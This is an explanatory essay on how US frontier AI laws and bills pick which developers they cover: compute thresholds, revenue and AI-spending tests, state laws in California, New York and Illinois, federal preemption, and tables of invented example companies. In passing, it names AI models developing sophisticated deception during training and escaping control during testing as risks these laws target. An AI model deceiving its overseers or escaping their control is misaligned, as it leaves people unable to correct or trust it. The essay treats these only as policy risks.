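Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that develop the most advanced models, rather than to models above a compute threshold or to a list of uses. They think the risk depends on how a company trains, tests, guards and uses its models. Their proposal leaves out software built for a single task, such as processing insurance claims. By their count, only five to ten US companies develop frontier systems.

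### Why a single model is a poor unit

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding without the massive training run that many people had expected. OpenAI's far smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also see no reason to assume that running hundreds of small models in parallel on one task is safer than running one large model.

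Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model can act on its own but lacks secret data about biological weapons, and whose much weaker model has some of that data. Both models might pass a rule that tests each one separately.

Rules for models also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers often fine-tune or combine existing models, so a duty to publish a safety report for each new one depends on how much change makes a model new. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give a federal official 180 days to write criteria for this. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by having developers disclose at regular intervals whether they had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they were training, storing or running. Between those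 reports, developers would also disclose any major decision likely to add a lot of risk, whatever they called the result.

This argument supports company-wide duties better than it supports company-based triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a hybrid law, which selects developers by compute but imposes company-wide duties, could be a sensible intermediate step. A spending trigger also avoids the need to count computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to revise it less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

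Spending is also hard to count. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on chips in a year and uses some to train models and the rest to answer customers' questions. The sample trigger has no rule for dividing that cost. If training took 20 percent of the chips' time, the company's research spending would be $800 million, below the $1 billion line. At 30 percent, it would be $1.2 billion, above the line. Only the company's own records would show the actual split.

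### Rich companies, small companies and split companies

A test based on revenue alone would cover supermarket chains. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids this by counting only money spent on models with broad abilities. It would not cover a bank that spent $2 billion a year on fraud detection and credit scoring. It would also cover a company that spent that much on general-purpose research but produced only weak models, which would waste some of the regulator's time.

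A test based on company size works less well for a small company with a strong model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that their approach might not be enough in that case. They argue that it would still be necessary because the leading developers would pose their own risks, such as sophisticated deception that emerges in models during training. Lawmakers could write another entity-based rule if only a manageable number of smaller companies had a dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Restricting who may possess or use strong models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but on how to regulate the models themselves, they write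 that "we do not have any very good answer".

This concession matters more as it becomes cheaper to match a leading model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. If so, a company could acquire much of a leading model's ability for far less than $1 billion.

A large developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners, and labor and banking law have tests for treating related companies as one. The FTC did something similar when it treated the five companies behind TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate as a single enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious.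 Their sample wording doesn't mention related companies, however, so a regulator would have to convince a court to treat them as one.

### What companies do just below a threshold

A company can also stay outside a size test by not growing. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and unusually few with just over. They used a model in which more productive firms grow larger to estimate how much the laws must cost to keep that many firms below 50, and found a cost equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

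Even a small percentage can have this effect. As a rough example, a firm that pays 49 workers €40,000 each has a payroll of €1.96 million, and hiring a fiftieth at the same pay raises it to €2 million. If the 2.3 percent then applies to the whole payroll, it adds another €46,000, so the fiftieth worker costs more than twice as much as the forty-ninth.

Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP because French wages don't adjust freely, and say it would be 1.3 percent if they did. Workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained. The totals depend heavily on the economists' model, but the cluster of firms just below 50 employees is visible in the data.

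AI developers near a revenue threshold are in a different position, because they would have to turn away customers to stay below it. Suppose a law's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue and cost a developer $10 million a year, and the developer makes 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of revenue. The profit on an extra $50 million of revenue would cover that cost, so staying below the threshold is more profitable only if the developer would otherwise have had revenue between $500 million and $550 million. Few companies train frontier models, and a fast-growing one might pass through that range within months, so clustering like that seen in France is unlikely. A spending threshold is easier to stay below, because a developer can delay a purchase or let a partner make it.

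### Compute plus revenue in three states

California's SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

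Every frontier developer has some duties, and those with enough revenue to count as large have more. All of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

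The $500 million can come from any business. A carmaker that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it had never sold any AI. A research lab that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold $100 million in services would not be one, because investment isn't revenue. The statute describes the large tier as being for "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of a young lab's resources.

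When the Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check than compute, because auditors and tax authorities already examine companies' accounts. The Legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need more legislation.

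New York enacted its frontier law in 2025, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that article and adds a new one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended one, so all three combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years.

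The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that passed the first chamber, uses nearly the same definitions as California. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and shortens the deadline for reporting most incidents to 72 hours. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

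Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that states with similar compute triggers might count compute differently, so that the same model could be covered by one law but not another. The wording shared by California and Illinois makes this less likely. Both count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", though each state will have to interpret that phrase for itself.

All three laws apply the revenue test only to companies that have already met the compute test, so the revenue test can only shrink the group each law covers. A strong model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is outside all three laws whether its developer earns $1 million a year or $100 billion. Lawmakers could instead cover any company that exceeds either a compute threshold or a spending threshold. That would cover a rich developer with an efficient model, but it would still miss a small developer with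 a similar model.

### Two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft largely follows the state definitions but requires even an ordinary frontier developer to have gross revenue above $50 million. A lab that had trained a powerful model but not yet sold anything would have had no duties under the draft, even though someone could steal the model or it could escape control during testing.

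In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they drew from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill has no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers. Its two higher tiers combine revenue with spending on AI, which moves it closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but every tier still has a compute condition.

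| Rule | Compute (operations) | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | Above 10^26 | Above $50 million in revenue for any duties |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Above 10^26 | Above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
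| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Above 10^26 | Above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a risk plan and hire an independent auditor each year. Very large developers would also need a federally licensed organization to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to AI research investment would spare smaller companies.

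The bill's $1 billion covers three years, so it averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The spending test also sorts companies differently from California's revenue test. A lab that trained a frontier model and, over three years, spent $1.5 billion on AI and took in $60 million in revenue would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California. A company with $800 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model and spent $400 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the bill.

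The text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts AI spending however a company treats it in its accounts, which closes one route for evasion. It also adds together the figures of affiliates, but it defines affiliates as companies where one controls the other, or both are under common control, "through an intermediary". California's definition covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal wording leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, so a developer could move spending into one. This is probably a drafting mistake, and courts might read past it, but Congress could easily fix it first.

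The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level best suited to covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

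The bill deals with distilled models only in its provision on suspending or restricting work. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would extend to models trained later, in substantial part, on that model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. An unrelated start-up that distilled the model on its own would apparently be free to continue. If the start-up's model was below 10^26 operations, the Secretary couldn't issue a separate order against it either, because the power covers only frontier models.

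Neither proposal is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Development, use and what states could still do

Both proposals would override some state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a much broader provision, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, from a budget bill. For three years, the Great American AI Act draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still apply general laws and regulate how companies distribute, offer and use AI after release.

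Some laws would be easy to classify. SB 53 regulates development, so California could not enforce it during those years. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates employers' use of hiring tools, so the city could still enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum expects difficulty with laws that affect both development and use. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably remain enforceable, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not.

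It can also be hard to tell whether a rule on hiring scores regulates development or use. Suppose a state required vendors to test their scoring models for bias before selling them. The timing suggests a rule about development, but the purpose would be to protect applicants when employers used the scores. A vendor that wanted to avoid the test would argue that the requirement regulates development, and the state would argue that it regulates use.

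The FRONTIER Act replaces this distinction with a list of three subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, or safety incident reporting. The clause has no expiration date. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The bias test would have a better chance under this bill, because hiring discrimination is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. California's suit against OpenAI should also be able to continue, since it relies on laws that don't single out AI developers.

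The clause is unclear about whether it blocks state duties already in force. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But it blocks "new" obligations, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new.

It's also unclear whether states could regulate smaller models, on which the bill imposes no duties. The clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, so developers below 10^26 operations could argue that it shields them from state rules too. A state could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so a transparency rule for smaller models doesn't concern catastrophic risk. That reply is weaker for incident reporting, because that part of the clause refers to safety incidents involving any "AI model". If courts accepted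 the developers' argument, no federal or state frontier safety law would require a start-up to report such an incident.

### Four companies under three tests

The four companies in the table are invented. The function test covers a company that builds or uses a system that materially influences decisions about jobs or loans, much as Colorado's law does. The compute test covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The combined test is California's test for a large frontier developer, which adds a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to the compute test.

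| Company | Function test | Compute test | Compute and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-score vendor: 40 employees, $8 million in revenue, a licensed language model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large frontier developer: a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, $6 billion in revenue | Not covered, unless it sells the model for such decisions | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up: a strong distilled model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, $20 million in revenue | Not covered, unless it sells the model for such decisions | Not covered | Not covered |
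| Bank: a small model that scores its own loan applicants, $3 billion in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harms the test misses | Stolen models, help with attacks, loss of control during testing | Wrongful rejections for jobs and loans, dangerous abilities in cheaper models | The same harms, and weak safeguards at rich labs with little revenue |

Whether a function test covers the bank depends on how lawmakers write it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't treat a bank that scores its own applicants as a consumer reporting agency. So if the bank's model scores someone wrongly from the bank's own records, that person has no right under the Act to dispute the score, but would have some right to an explanation or review under a law like Colorado's.

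The function test covers the vendor's scores but not the licensed model underneath them, so it would miss the theft of that model or an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face.

The two compute tests give the same result for all four companies. The results would differ for a lab that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $100 million last year. California would require the lab to publish a report on the model and to report critical incidents, but not to have a plan for preventing them. The lab could afford such a plan if investors had given it billions.

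The start-up's model can do much of what the large developer's model can, but none of the three tests covers it unless the start-up sells it for use in hiring or lending. In Europe the Commission could still designate the model individually, while an American state would probably have to wait for harm and then sue under its general laws.
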